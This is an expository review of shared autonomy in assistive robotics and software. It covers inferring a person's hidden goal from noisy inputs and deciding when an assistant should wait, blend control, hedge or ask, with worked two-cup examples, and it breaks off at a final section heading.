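# Inferring a Person's Goal from Noisy Signals in Shared Autonomy, and When an Assistant Should Act

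## Helping a person whose goal is hidden

In shared autonomy, a person and an automated system jointly control a task or device in pursuit of the person's goal. In the standard case, someone uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of several objects on a table. Steering is slow and fiddly, but the arm's software can plan the reach and the grasp. The only information it lacks to finish the job straight away is which object the person wants.

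Engineers have built such systems for people with motor impairments who use robotic arms or powered wheelchairs, and for remote handling and surgery. The automated partner, or assistant, can also be a household helper rather than a joystick-controlled arm. *NOPA* (2023) poses the same problem for such a helper, which has to infer what a person is trying to do and help them do it faster. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) includes a gift-wrapping task in which a person wraps one box while a robot stamps another. The robot does better if it can tell which box the person is about to take.

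Javdani and colleagues give two reasons why asking people to state their goal at the start often works poorly. Many goals lie on a continuum, such as where exactly to set an object down or how large a bite of food to cut, so nobody can name them precisely. Earlier studies also suggested that requiring explicit statements leads to poor collaboration. The alternative is to infer the goal from what the person is already doing, but the assistant then has to decide how much to do based on a guess. According to the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), users still have a high workload when the assistant has too little autonomy and lose some of their sense of control when it has too much.

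The goal set is the list of goals the assistant considers possible. A signal is anything the person does or says that carries evidence about the goal, such as a push on the joystick, a glance or a sentence. The belief is the probability the assistant assigns to each goal, given the signals so far. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a tote-emptying system whose goal set has six members. Each starts with a probability of 1/6, and the belief shifts as the operator moves the arm and looks around the screen.

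### Why signals are noisy, and early ones weak

Part of the noise comes from the control device. A robot hand moves in six dimensions, three of position and three of rotation, but a joystick covers only two. The usual fix is modal control, in which the person cycles through modes that each steer some of the dimensions. People with severe motor impairments can often use only a sip-and-puff device, a straw that is even more limited than a joystick. Its four inputs (hard sip, soft sip, hard puff, soft puff) must both move the robot and switch modes.

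Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, had ten people steer a simulated robot by breathing through a straw. Their model separates the input a person intends from the input the device measures. The two can differ because the person misremembers which puff does what, or because fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw affects the breath. In the trials that people completed without assistance, they made up to three times as many mode switches as the course required. An assistant that treated every switch as intentional would often have been wrong.

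Gaze seems to be a better early signal, because people fixate on a target before their hand starts to move. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) base their argument for gaze control in *Gaze2Act* on decades of research showing this. But operating a robot changes where people look, and much of their attention goes to the robot. In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, Aronson and Admoni (2022) had 12 participants steer an arm to one of two cups while an eye tracker followed their gaze. There was no goal-directed fixation in 33 of 95 trials. When there was one, confidence in the gaze prediction generally jumped from chance to near certainty, whereas confidence in the joystick prediction rose smoothly over the trial.

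Verbal instructions can also leave the goal unclear. Zuo and colleagues point out that an instruction given once works poorly when a person wants one of several identical objects or changes target midway. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks for "the red key" in a room with three red keys. The assistant can tell which key is meant only by combining the request with what the speaker is doing and might be trying to reach. Newer systems that guess the goal from camera images with a vision-language model add further noise, since the top-ranked guess often flips back and forth, according to *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026).

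Early signals would be weak even without this noise. Aronson and Admoni explain why with a small robot that starts on the left of a plane and must reach one of two goals on the right, one high and one low. At first, the robot can only make progress towards either goal by going right. The person pushes right whichever goal they have, but the assistant doesn't need to know the goal yet because it would also go right. Near the end, the person pushes up or down, which reveals the goal. The difficulty arises in between, when the best motion is a diagonal that depends on the goal but the person may still be pushing right. They may have no better choice if the control mode accepts only one direction at a time.

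The two-cup study had the same structure. Aronson and Admoni knew from earlier work that people tend to move the arm forward and level the gripper, which every goal requires, before doing anything specific to one cup. So a good part of the uncertainty comes from the task and the interface, and would remain even with a more careful operator.

### The hidden goal as a decision problem

Researchers use the mathematics of sequential decisions to work out what an assistant should do. A state describes everything that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the arm and the cups. An action is something an agent can do in that state, such as moving the hand left for a moment. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. Each step earns a reward, for example −1 for every second before the person has the cup.

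The value of a state, V, is the total reward to expect from there on under the best policy. The value of an action, Q, is the reward for taking it now plus the value of wherever it leads:

Q(state, action) = reward + expected V(next state)

V(state) = the largest Q(state, action) over all available actions

Together with the probabilities of moving from one state to another, these parts make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the route that led there. If the assistant had the person's goal, that would be the end of the matter: compute Q for that goal and take the action with the highest value. (Many robotics papers count costs to minimise where others count rewards to maximise. Only the sign changes.)

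When the goal is unknown, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see part of the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence. Any part of the state can be hidden in a POMDP, but work on shared autonomy usually assumes a milder case in which the assistant sees the arm, the objects and the person's inputs, and only the goal is hidden. Javdani and colleagues write the full state as a pair (x, g), where x is the visible world and g is the goal, and they assume that g stays fixed during the task.

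An assistant that cannot observe the person's goal needs a policy that maps the visible state and its belief about the goal to an action. Under such a policy, stopping to watch or asking the person a question can be worthwhile even though it makes no progress towards any cup, because it can sharpen the belief and so lead to better help a moment later. A full solution of the POMDP would weigh progress against information at every step. Finding one is generally infeasible when states and actions are continuous, as they are for a moving arm, so practical systems simplify the problem, and they differ considerably in what they leave out.

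### Updating the belief

Bayes' rule turns each signal into a change of belief:

belief(g) ∝ prior(g) × P(signal | state, g)

The assistant multiplies the probability it gave to goal g before the signal by the probability of the signal if g were the goal. It does this for every goal in the set, then rescales the results so they add up to 1 (the sign ∝, "proportional to", stands for the rescaling). It uses the new belief as the prior for the next signal.

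Repeating the step this way assumes that, once the goal and the state are known, one signal carries no further information about the next. Genua and colleagues extend this assumption across channels, multiplying the likelihood of the operator's motion by that of the operator's gaze.

The assistant should infer the person's goal only from the person's signals. Suppose it slightly favors the left cup and moves the arm toward it. If it then treated the arm's position as evidence, its own movement would make it more confident that the person wants the left cup. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by counting only the joystick inputs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which an assistant that has not yet acted treats its own inaction as evidence that the person's goal requires no help.

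What remains is the likelihood model, P(signal | state, g), the assistant's assumption about how probable each signal is under each goal. The most common choice is the noisily rational person, who picks better actions more often but not always:

P(action | state, g) = exp(β × Q(state, action, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(state, a′, g))

Here Q(state, action, g) is the value of the action for someone whose goal is g, and the sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken. The number β sets how consistently the person chooses higher-value actions.

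In an invented example, the arm is midway between two cups, each 15 seconds of steering away, and value is minus the number of seconds until the grasp. For someone who wants the left cup, a one-second push to the left has Q = −15. A one-second push to the right has Q = −17, since it uses up a second and leaves 16 to go. Only the difference of 2 between these values affects how often the person pushes each way. At β = 0 the person pushes left half the time, so the assistant's belief never changes. At β = 0.42 they push left 70% of the time, and at β = 1 about 88%. As β grows without limit they never err, and one push is enough to identify the goal. A designer who chooses a higher β therefore makes the assistant trust each input more.

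Published values of β differ widely. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, used 0.1, Aronson and Admoni in effect used 1, and Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, used 5. A higher β here does not mean that a group had more faith in its users, because β multiplies value and the groups measure value in different units. Mullen and colleagues use minus the squared distance to the goal, while Tung and colleagues use a ratio of path efficiency.

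Javdani and colleagues take the exponential form from work by Ziebart, who showed that a predictor that minimises its worst-case loss assigns probabilities that fall exponentially with cost. The form is also convenient because the function that predicts the person's actions can be used to choose the assistant's.

Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, instead model a person who follows the best policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts at random. With two possible actions and ε = 0.6, that person also picks the better one 70% of the time. The two models differ when there are more than two actions. Under the exponential rule, a large mistake is much less likely than a small one, while under the ε rule the random part makes both equally likely. Either model can misdescribe a real person, and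 the assistant's belief about the goal will then be wrong in ways the calculation does not show.

### The two-cup example

A simple example lets us compare policies using the same numbers. A person wants one of two cups, left or right, and each is equally likely at first. Each input from the person points to the cup they want with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. With the figures above, this corresponds to a β of about 0.42 per second.

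Suppose the first input points left. The left cup gets 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the right cup 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and after rescaling the belief in the left cup is 0.70. If the second input also points left, the products are 0.49 and 0.09, and the belief rises to 0.845. If it points right, both products are 0.21 and the assistant is back at even odds. Opposite inputs cancel, so the belief depends only on the net number of inputs to one side, not on their order or total number. Each net input multiplies the odds for that side by 7/3.

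| Net inputs to one side | Belief in that cup | Odds | Remaining uncertainty (entropy, in bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 5.4 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 12.7 to 1 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 29.6 to 1 | 0.21 |

Entropy, in the last column, is a standard measure of how spread out a belief is. It equals 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for certainty. Genua and colleagues scale it to run from 0 to 1 whatever the number of goals, and use the result to decide how much control their system takes.

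The belief rises by less with each net input, by 0.20 for the first and then by 0.145, 0.082 and 0.040. Not every input adds to the net count. After two inputs, there is a 49% chance that both were right and a 42% chance that they disagreed, which returns the belief to its starting value. In the remaining 9% of cases, both were wrong, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.845 to the cup the person does not want.

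A second kind of signal updates the odds in the same way. If a glance lands on the intended cup 80% of the time, it multiplies the odds for that cup by 4. One push and one glance to the same side then give odds of 28 to 3, or a belief of 0.90.

If the assistant helps with the right cup, the person saves 10 seconds. If it helps with the wrong one, the person loses 20, because someone has to stop the arm and bring it back. The person also loses 1 second for each further input the assistant waits for before helping. Never helping saves 0 seconds. Acting on a blind guess therefore loses 5 seconds on average, but waiting for certainty is also a bad choice because the assistant never becomes completely certain.

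All these numbers are illustrative, and the example makes the assistant's task easier in one respect. The person's first input is as informative as any later one, whereas Aronson and Admoni's participants tended to begin with movements that suited both cups.

### When should it act?

Suppose that after one input, the assistant's belief in one goal is 0.70. Researchers have proposed five broad options for what it should do next. It can wait until its belief in one goal passes a confidence threshold (0.9 in the simulations by Tung and colleagues) and then commit, acting as if that goal were the true one. It can hedge, as Javdani and colleagues propose, by immediately doing whatever is useful for several goals that are still likely, such as moving the hand forward when both cups lie ahead. It can treat the situation as an assistance game, a two-player game with one shared reward in which only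 the person knows the goal. The person then has a reason to make the goal plain, and the assistant has a reason to interpret their actions as attempts to do so. It can ask, as the system by Mullen and colleagues does when it squeezes the person's wrist and vibrates to show which direction of input would help most. Or it can correct the person's commands directly, without using goals, through a policy trained on rewards or on expert movements. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this last approach from its own goal-based method.

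Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is how soon a goal becomes identifiable, meaning that the signals so far are enough to distinguish it from the other possible goals. If this takes a second, an assistant loses almost nothing by waiting, but if it happens only when the hand is nearly at the cup, an assistant that waits can hardly help. The second is how much early and late help benefit or harm people. The 10 seconds saved and 20 lost in the example are placeholders, and the real values have to be measured. The third is what happens when the assistant's model is wrong, either because the person does not behave as the likelihood model assumes or because they want something outside the goal set.

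## Waiting until the goal is clear enough

Most shared-autonomy systems have waited for a confidence threshold and then committed to one goal, a policy that roboticists call predict-then-act.

The main reason to wait is that wrong help can leave a person worse off than a plain joystick would, whereas a person who gets no help can still steer to the cup, only slowly. The person also keeps steering while the assistant waits, which provides more evidence about the goal. An assistant that waits a second gives up a second of help but can then make a better guess.

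Early help can also make a person's movements less informative about their goal. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) had eight people control a robot arm by moving their own arms in front of a body tracker. The robot predicted the goal correctly for a smaller share of each trial when it took over eagerly than when it helped cautiously. Dragan and Srinivasa attributed this to people moving less precisely when the robot was eager.

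### When help beats doing nothing

Suppose for now that the assistant gets only one chance to decide. In the two-cup example, right help saves 10 seconds and wrong help loses 20. If p is the belief in the leading cup, helping is worth

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

seconds on average. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the assistant should help when p exceeds 2/3. More generally, if right help gains G and wrong help loses L, the threshold is L / (L + G). Only the ratio of the two matters. When mistakes cost as much as successes gain, the assistant should act on anything better than even odds. The 0.9 threshold of Tung and colleagues makes sense as a one-shot rule only if a mistake costs nine times what a success gains.

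*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) is an early statement of this rule for software. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read each email that a person opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. To make this estimate, it used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

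LookOut bases its decision on four utilities, for acting or not acting when the person wants the service and when they don't. The expected utility of acting rises linearly with the probability that the person wants help, while that of not acting typically falls. The threshold for acting is the probability at which the two lines cross, which is again 2/3 with the two-cup penalties.

Horvitz then adds the option of asking the person. A question usually annoys people less than unwanted action, but it is worth less than wanted action taken without asking. This gives two thresholds, one between silence and asking and the other between asking and acting. For example, using invented numbers on his scale from 0 to 1, suppose wanted action is worth 1 and unwanted action 0. Suppose also that silence is worth 0.4 if the person wanted help and 0.9 if they didn't, and that a question is worth 0.8 if they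 wanted help and 0.7 if they didn't. If the program can't ask, it should act when the probability that the person wants help is above 0.60. Being able to ask raises the threshold for acting, so the program should stay silent below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.78, and act only above 0.78.

The thresholds also depend on circumstances. The threshold for acting rises when the person is deep in another task, because an unwanted pop-up is more disruptive then. It falls when the screen is larger, because a needless calendar window covers less of what the person is looking at, and when the person is in a hurry, because going without help does more harm. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

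These are comparisons between options at a single moment. Horvitz handled timing separately. He measured how long people looked at messages of different lengths before they called up the scheduling service, and delayed LookOut's offers to match. The calculation changes when waiting is one of the options.

### Why the threshold rises when the assistant can wait

Problems of this kind are known as optimal stopping problems. At each step, the assistant can stop and take what its present belief is worth, or pay for one more observation and decide again. The value of a belief is the better of the two:

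V(belief) = max[value of acting now, expected V(next belief) − cost of waiting]

In the two-cup example, waiting for another input takes 1 second. Suppose the person has made one net input to the left, so the assistant's belief that they want the left cup is 0.70. Acting now would save an expected 30 × 0.70 − 20 = 1.0 second compared with doing nothing, so under the one-shot rule the assistant should help.

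To value waiting, suppose the assistant will commit once it has two net inputs to one side, where the belief is 0.845 and acting is worth 5.34 seconds. The chance that the next input also points left is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Otherwise the assistant is back at even odds, and one further input, costing another second, will put it one net input to one side again. If W is the value of waiting at one net input, then

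W = −1 + 0.58 × 5.34 + 0.42 × (W − 1)

which gives W = 2.9. Waiting is worth nearly three times as much as acting.

At two net inputs, acting becomes better than waiting. One more input would raise the belief to 0.927 with probability 0.64, making help worth 7.8 seconds, or lower it to 0.70 with probability 0.36. After a deduction for the extra input, waiting is worth 5.0 seconds and acting is worth 5.3. The best rule is therefore to commit at two net inputs. Any belief threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.845 produces the same behaviour.

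| Net inputs required | Commitments to the right cup | Average inputs watched | Average value of help once given (seconds) | Value from the start (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 9.0 | −0.3 |

An assistant that follows the one-shot rule commits after the first input and saves the person no time on average. A 0.9 threshold means waiting for three net inputs, which saves half a second less than the best rule. Waiting for four is worse than never helping. Even the best rule saves only 1.9 seconds of a possible 10, because mistakes and waiting use up the rest.

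These results depend on how much time is lost to waiting and to wrong help. If each wait lost half a second, the assistant should wait for three net inputs. If wrong help lost only 5 seconds, it should commit after the first. If each wait lost more than about 1.55 seconds, watching for any length of time would lose more time than it saved, and the assistant should leave the person alone.

The best rule here is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s for wartime quality control. The test decides between two hypotheses. After each observation, it multiplies a running ratio by the probability of that observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. It accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio reaches an upper limit, accepts the second if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise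 takes another observation. If the acceptable probability of each kind of error is e, the limits are approximately (1 − e)/e and e/(1 − e).

In the two-cup example, where both cups start out equally likely, this ratio is the same as the odds. Committing at two net inputs sets the upper limit at 5.4 and the lower one at 0.18, which gives an error rate of 15.5%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. An assistant that always watched five inputs and went with the majority would choose the right cup 83.7% of the time. Wald's test is right slightly more often and needs only 3.4 inputs on average, because it stops early when the inputs agree. However, the wait is unpredictable. The assistant commits after two inputs in 58% of cases, but in 7% it is still undecided after six.

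The proof assumes two hypotheses and independent, equally informative observations, conditions that shared autonomy rarely meets. Movements that suit both cups don't change the ratio, but the time lost to waiting still grows. Help also becomes less valuable as the hand approaches the cup. When help can save only 2 seconds and a mistake still loses 20, even the one-shot threshold rises to 0.91. If the assistant waits too long, its best choice may therefore be not to act at all.

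### Phasing the help in

Blending lets the assistant help a little when its guess is weak and more as the guess improves, whereas an assistant that has to commit either helps fully or not at all. Dragan and Srinivasa set out the general scheme in their 2012 paper and developed it in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). They showed that many earlier methods, such as force fields that steer a wheelchair away from obstacles, are versions of it.

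The robot first predicts the goal. A crude predictor picks the object nearest to the hand. A better one asks how much of a detour the person's path would be if each object were the goal:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−cost of path so far − cost of best remaining path) / exp(−cost of best path from the start)

Suppose a person's hand starts 10 units from cup A and 14 from cup B. After moving 6 units, it is 7 units from A and 8.5 from B. A is nearer, but the path is a detour of 6 + 7 − 10 = 3 units for someone who wants A and only 0.5 for someone who wants B. If the likelihood of a detour of d units is proportional to exp(−d), and both cups were equally likely at first, the odds favour B by exp(2.5), or about 12 to 1. The robot then plans its own command for reaching the predicted goal.

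Next, the assistant calculates its confidence in the prediction. This can be the probability of the predicted goal. In their study, Dragan and Srinivasa based confidence on distance, using c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm.

An arbitration function turns this confidence into a weight α between 0 and 1. Dragan and Srinivasa's timid function rises with confidence but levels off before the robot has full control. Their aggressive function hands over control as soon as confidence passes a threshold. The arm then executes

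(1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

If the person pushes straight ahead at 10 cm per second and the robot would move 8 cm ahead and 6 cm to the left each second, a weight of α = 0.5 moves the arm 9 cm ahead and 3 cm to the left each second. With α = 0 the person has full control, and with α = 1 the robot does. Predict-then-act is therefore blending with a weight that jumps from 0 to 1, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) also notes. The same paper points out that some commands can't be averaged. For example, a device that accepts only discrete moves has no command halfway between "up" and "right".

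Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, whatever the person does, blending cannot trap the arm in one place except in contrived cases, such as when the robot always exactly cancels the person's input. Their users could also correct the robot when it set off for the wrong object. They moved against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. These corrections took time, and the aggressive function was faster overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. By 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa had concluded that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in both itself and the user, and even on who the user is.

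Blending is still common. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, classified 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 in three leading robotics venues. They found that 32 blended inputs and 22 inferred the person's intent or goal.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, follow the same steps with newer components. Their robot has a separate policy, learned from demonstrations, for grasping each of three objects. It updates its belief about the person's goal by comparing their commands with what each policy would do, both at that instant and over the last six time steps. The instantaneous comparison detects a change of mind quickly, and the longer one smooths out noise.

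This system measures confidence as the gap between the two highest beliefs. In the two-cup example, the gap is 0.40 after one net input and 0.69 after two. The measure matters more with three goals, because a threshold on the highest belief alone would treat beliefs of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 the same as beliefs of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The gap is only 0.05 in the first case, where two goals are almost equally likely, and 0.25 in the second.

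The robot's own command is also an average, weighted by belief, of what the three policies recommend. Blending saved time in the 12-person study but did not make the person's and robot's commands agree more closely. When people switched back and forth between objects, the two disagreed more than they did without assistance.

### When two good commands make a bad one

A more basic problem with averaging is that it can combine two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose a post stands in the way of a wheelchair. If the person steers left around it and the planner steers right, the average steers the wheelchair into the post. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that this problem follows from the assumptions behind a weighted average.

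Trautman shows that linear blending is equivalent to treating the person's input and the robot's plan as two bell curves, multiplying them and taking the peak. This is reasonable if there is one good route. With a post in the way, the good routes form two separate peaks, and a single bell curve keeps only one of them. Trautman's alternative keeps both by scoring every combination of a route for the person and a route for the robot on how likely each route is and how well the two agree. Agreement falls off as exp(−distance² / 2γ), where γ sets how closely the robot must follow the person. The robot then executes its part of the best combination.

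The post is at position 0, and the two safe routes are at −2 and +2. The planner slightly prefers the right-hand route, scoring it 0.55 against 0.45 for the left, but the person is steering toward −2. An equal blend of the two would steer the robot to 0, where it would hit the post. With γ = 4, the left route scores 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 and the right one scores 0.55 × exp(−2) ≈ 0.07, so the robot goes left with the person.

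A guard that overrides unsafe commands is the obvious fix, but it can backfire, as Trautman (2016) shows with an example in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*. A robot has to reach a service elevator on the far side of a crowd waiting for another elevator. The operator hears the crowd's elevator arriving, realises that the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The guard detects only people in the way, so it overrides the operator's command and sends the robot to the edge of the corridor, where the moving crowd boxes it in.

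Trautman also objects to inferring a goal from the person's inputs, planning for that goal, and then averaging the plan with the same inputs. The plan already depends on those inputs, so he considers using them again statistically unsound. His objection applies directly to Dragan and Srinivasa's scheme.

The averaging objection seems right to me geometrically, and one counterexample is enough to establish it. How often it matters is less clear, since the 2016 scenarios are thought experiments. Trautman also acknowledges that nobody knows the full joint distribution his method needs, so a working system has to approximate it. Averaging between two cups does no harm if the space between them is empty, but it might knock over a bottle standing there. An assistant that waits and then commits avoids this problem because it never executes a mixture.

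Newer methods learn the blend instead of using a fixed formula. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) present BRACE, a neural network that sets the weight from the belief in every goal, the state of the task and nearby obstacles. They contrast it with Dragan and Srinivasa's method, which they say uses a fixed weight, although the 2012 paper makes the weight depend on confidence. The larger difference is that BRACE trains goal inference and the choice of weight together, so a belief that leads to bad help gets corrected even if it was statistically accurate.

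Farhadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best weight falls as the goal becomes more uncertain and rises as the surroundings become more constrained. The system behaved this way with 12 people steering a cursor, and its average weight rose from 0.28 to 0.74 as the goal became clear. Replacing the belief with a uniform one made tasks take 27% longer. Training the goal-inference part first and then freezing it gave a success rate of 81.5%, compared with 94.9% when both parts kept learning together.

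This answers only part of Trautman's criticism, because BRACE still executes a weighted average. It can learn to avoid intermediate weights near obstacles, and in a simulated pick-and-place task it had about half as many collisions as a method that learned without an explicit belief (0.22 against 0.41 on average). But if the person is going left around the post and the planner is going right, BRACE can only choose how much control each of them gets. It can't switch the planner's route to the left. The proof doesn't cover this case either, since it assumes that the value of help peaks smoothly at some best weight, whereas here giving either one full control is safe and an intermediate weight causes a crash.

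### Learning when to speak

A conversational assistant either speaks or stays quiet, with no command to blend, so Horvitz's thresholds apply again. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, study an assistant that follows its user's conversations and occasionally offers a hint of one to three words, such as a name the user is trying to remember. At every pause, a gate takes the conversation so far and outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the assistant offers a hint if the score reaches a threshold.

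They tested gates on 28,058 pauses from 866 dialogues, of which about 12% called for a hint. One gate, built on a small language model with a billion parameters and using a threshold of 0.60, triggered a hint at 84% of the pauses that called for one and at only 3.5% of those that didn't. Because pauses that didn't call for a hint were about seven times as common, they still accounted for 23.5% of the hints it triggered.

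A stricter gate reduces both interruptions and help. With this gate in front of a small hint generator, 24% of the hints that users received matched the reference answer exactly. Limiting false alarms to 1% raised that to 30%, but the share of needed hints that arrived and were exactly right fell from 26% to 21%. Talukder and Haque let whoever deploys the system decide how strict to make the gate, arguing that a false alarm interrupts everyone in the conversation while a miss leaves the user no worse off.

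They also combined the gate and the hint generator in one 16-layer model. The model decides at layer 6 or layer 10, depending on the version, whether to give a hint. It runs the remaining layers only if it will give one, so staying silent takes less compute. Over three training runs, the layer-10 version was about as accurate as the separate gate.

Horvitz's formula requires a probability, and a gate's score may not be one. Talukder and Haque chose a threshold of 0.60 because it gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of given hints that were wanted with the share of wanted hints that were given. If 0.60 were a true probability, it would imply that an unwanted hint does one and a half times as much harm as a useful one does good, but they did not choose it on that basis. The gate that ranked pauses best also gave them the least accurate probabilities. Thresholds did not transfer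 between models either, and one gate's F1 score fell by 28 points when it used another gate's threshold.

A language model wrote the dialogues and labelled the moments that needed a hint, so it is uncertain how well any of this matches what people want. Human raters judged what the assistant said at those moments, but not whether it had picked the right moments. On recordings of real meetings, a trained gate ranked a moment that needed a hint above one that didn't 83.5% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a baseline that used only observable metadata.

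## Helping at once in ways that serve every likely goal

An assistant that waits for a threshold or blends by confidence usually picks one goal and then decides how far to trust that choice. An assistant can also act without choosing, by doing what helps with several likely goals. If two cups both lie ahead, for example, moving the hand forward helps with either.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built a general method on this observation. Their assistant takes the action with the best expected value over its whole belief about the person's goal, so it never has to settle on one goal. The gift-wrapping robot mentioned earlier uses the same method. When the wrapper's hand is heading for either the green box or the white one, the robot can start moving towards the remaining boxes before it knows which of the two the person wants.

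### Planning as if the answer came next

An exact solution would have to account for every way the assistant's belief could develop. If the assistant has five possible motions at each step and the person has five possible inputs, each step multiplies the number of possible futures by 25, and after ten steps there are about 95 trillion.

Hindsight optimization removes this branching with one false assumption, namely that the assistant will learn the goal straight after its next action. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling had introduced the same shortcut in 1995 under the name QMDP. The value of an action becomes

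Q(belief, action) = Σ belief(g) × Q(state, action, g)

where the sum runs over the goal set. Each term on the right comes from an ordinary MDP with a known goal, so the assistant needs one plan per goal instead of one per possible future. An earlier system by Kris Hauser (2013) had also planned for the whole belief, but under the opposite assumption that no more information would ever arrive.

Javdani and colleagues simplified the values further by assuming that the person would let go of the controls and the robot would finish the reach alone. Under this assumption, the assistant doesn't have to predict how the person would steer later, and for simple costs the values can be calculated with a formula. They also added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the robot's motion and the motion the person commanded, because earlier studies suggested that people like to stay in control.

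A single goal can have several acceptable endings. In an example from Javdani and colleagues, a robot hand can grasp a ball in 16 ways, and a person who wants the ball is happy with any of them. The assistant therefore uses the lowest cost among the grasps. The researchers proved that this is the right cost for the goal as a whole, provided that motions have predictable effects.

### A hand between two goals, and a hand in front of them

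In one of the two hand positions Javdani and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the hand is directly between two goals, so any motion towards one is a motion away from the other. The assistant gives no help when the goals are equally likely, and its help then increases linearly with its confidence, which they define as the difference between the probabilities it assigns to the two goals.

The straight line follows from the squared penalty. Suppose the assistant adds a movement of size *a* to the left. This saves *a* if the person wants the left cup and loses *a* if they want the right one, so the expected saving is *a* times the confidence, *c*. Subtracting the penalty, *a*², leaves *ac* − *a*², which is largest when *a* = *c*/2. The added movement is 0 at even odds, 0.2 when the belief in the left cup is 0.70, and 0.5 at certainty. In this position, hindsight optimization amounts to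 the confidence-based blending of Dragan and Srinivasa.

In the other position, both cups are ahead of the hand, 40 cm forward and 30 cm to either side, so each is 50 cm away. Moving 1 cm forward brings the hand about 0.8 cm closer to both cups. Moving 1 cm left brings it about 0.6 cm closer to the left cup and takes it about 0.6 cm further from the right one. Forward motion is therefore worth 0.8 at any belief, while leftward motion is worth 0.6 × *c*, which is 0 at even odds and 0.24 at a belief of 0.70. At even odds, the assistant moves the hand straight ahead. At 0.70, it steers about 17 degrees to the left, compared with 37 degrees for the direct line to the left cup.

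This method averages values, whereas the robot built by Chen and colleagues averages commands. Averaging values can avoid the crash in Trautman's wheelchair example because steering straight at the post scores badly under every goal. This works only if the values account for collisions, which the simple distance-based cost function in Javdani and colleagues' experiments did not.

The choice of value function also affects where the arm comes to rest. Mullen and colleagues used the same belief-weighted rule with minus the squared distance as the value, which is quick enough to recompute a thousand times a second. A belief-weighted sum of squared distances is smallest at the belief-weighted average of the goals' positions. With the cups 60 cm apart and a belief of 0.70 in the left cup, that point is 12 cm left of centre. If the value were minus the plain distance, the best resting place would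 be the left cup itself at any belief above 0.5. An arm using squared distance therefore hovers between the cups until the person makes the goal clear, while one using plain distance drifts towards the likelier cup even if the person does nothing, though slowly when that cup is only slightly likelier.

Farhadi and colleagues give a more general account of when ignorance of the goal is harmless. For an assistant that chooses a single weight for its own command, they show that the loss from not knowing the goal is, on average,

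½ × curvature × (best weight for the true goal − weight chosen)²

where curvature measures how sharply the value falls away from its peak. The loss is zero if every goal calls for the same weight, and small if the goals call for nearly the same one. This sits awkwardly with their other theorem, that the best weight always falls as the goal becomes less certain. If every goal calls for the same weight, the best weight cannot depend on the belief at all. Uncertainty is a reason to help less only where the goals disagree about what help to give.

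### Why the exact problem is hard

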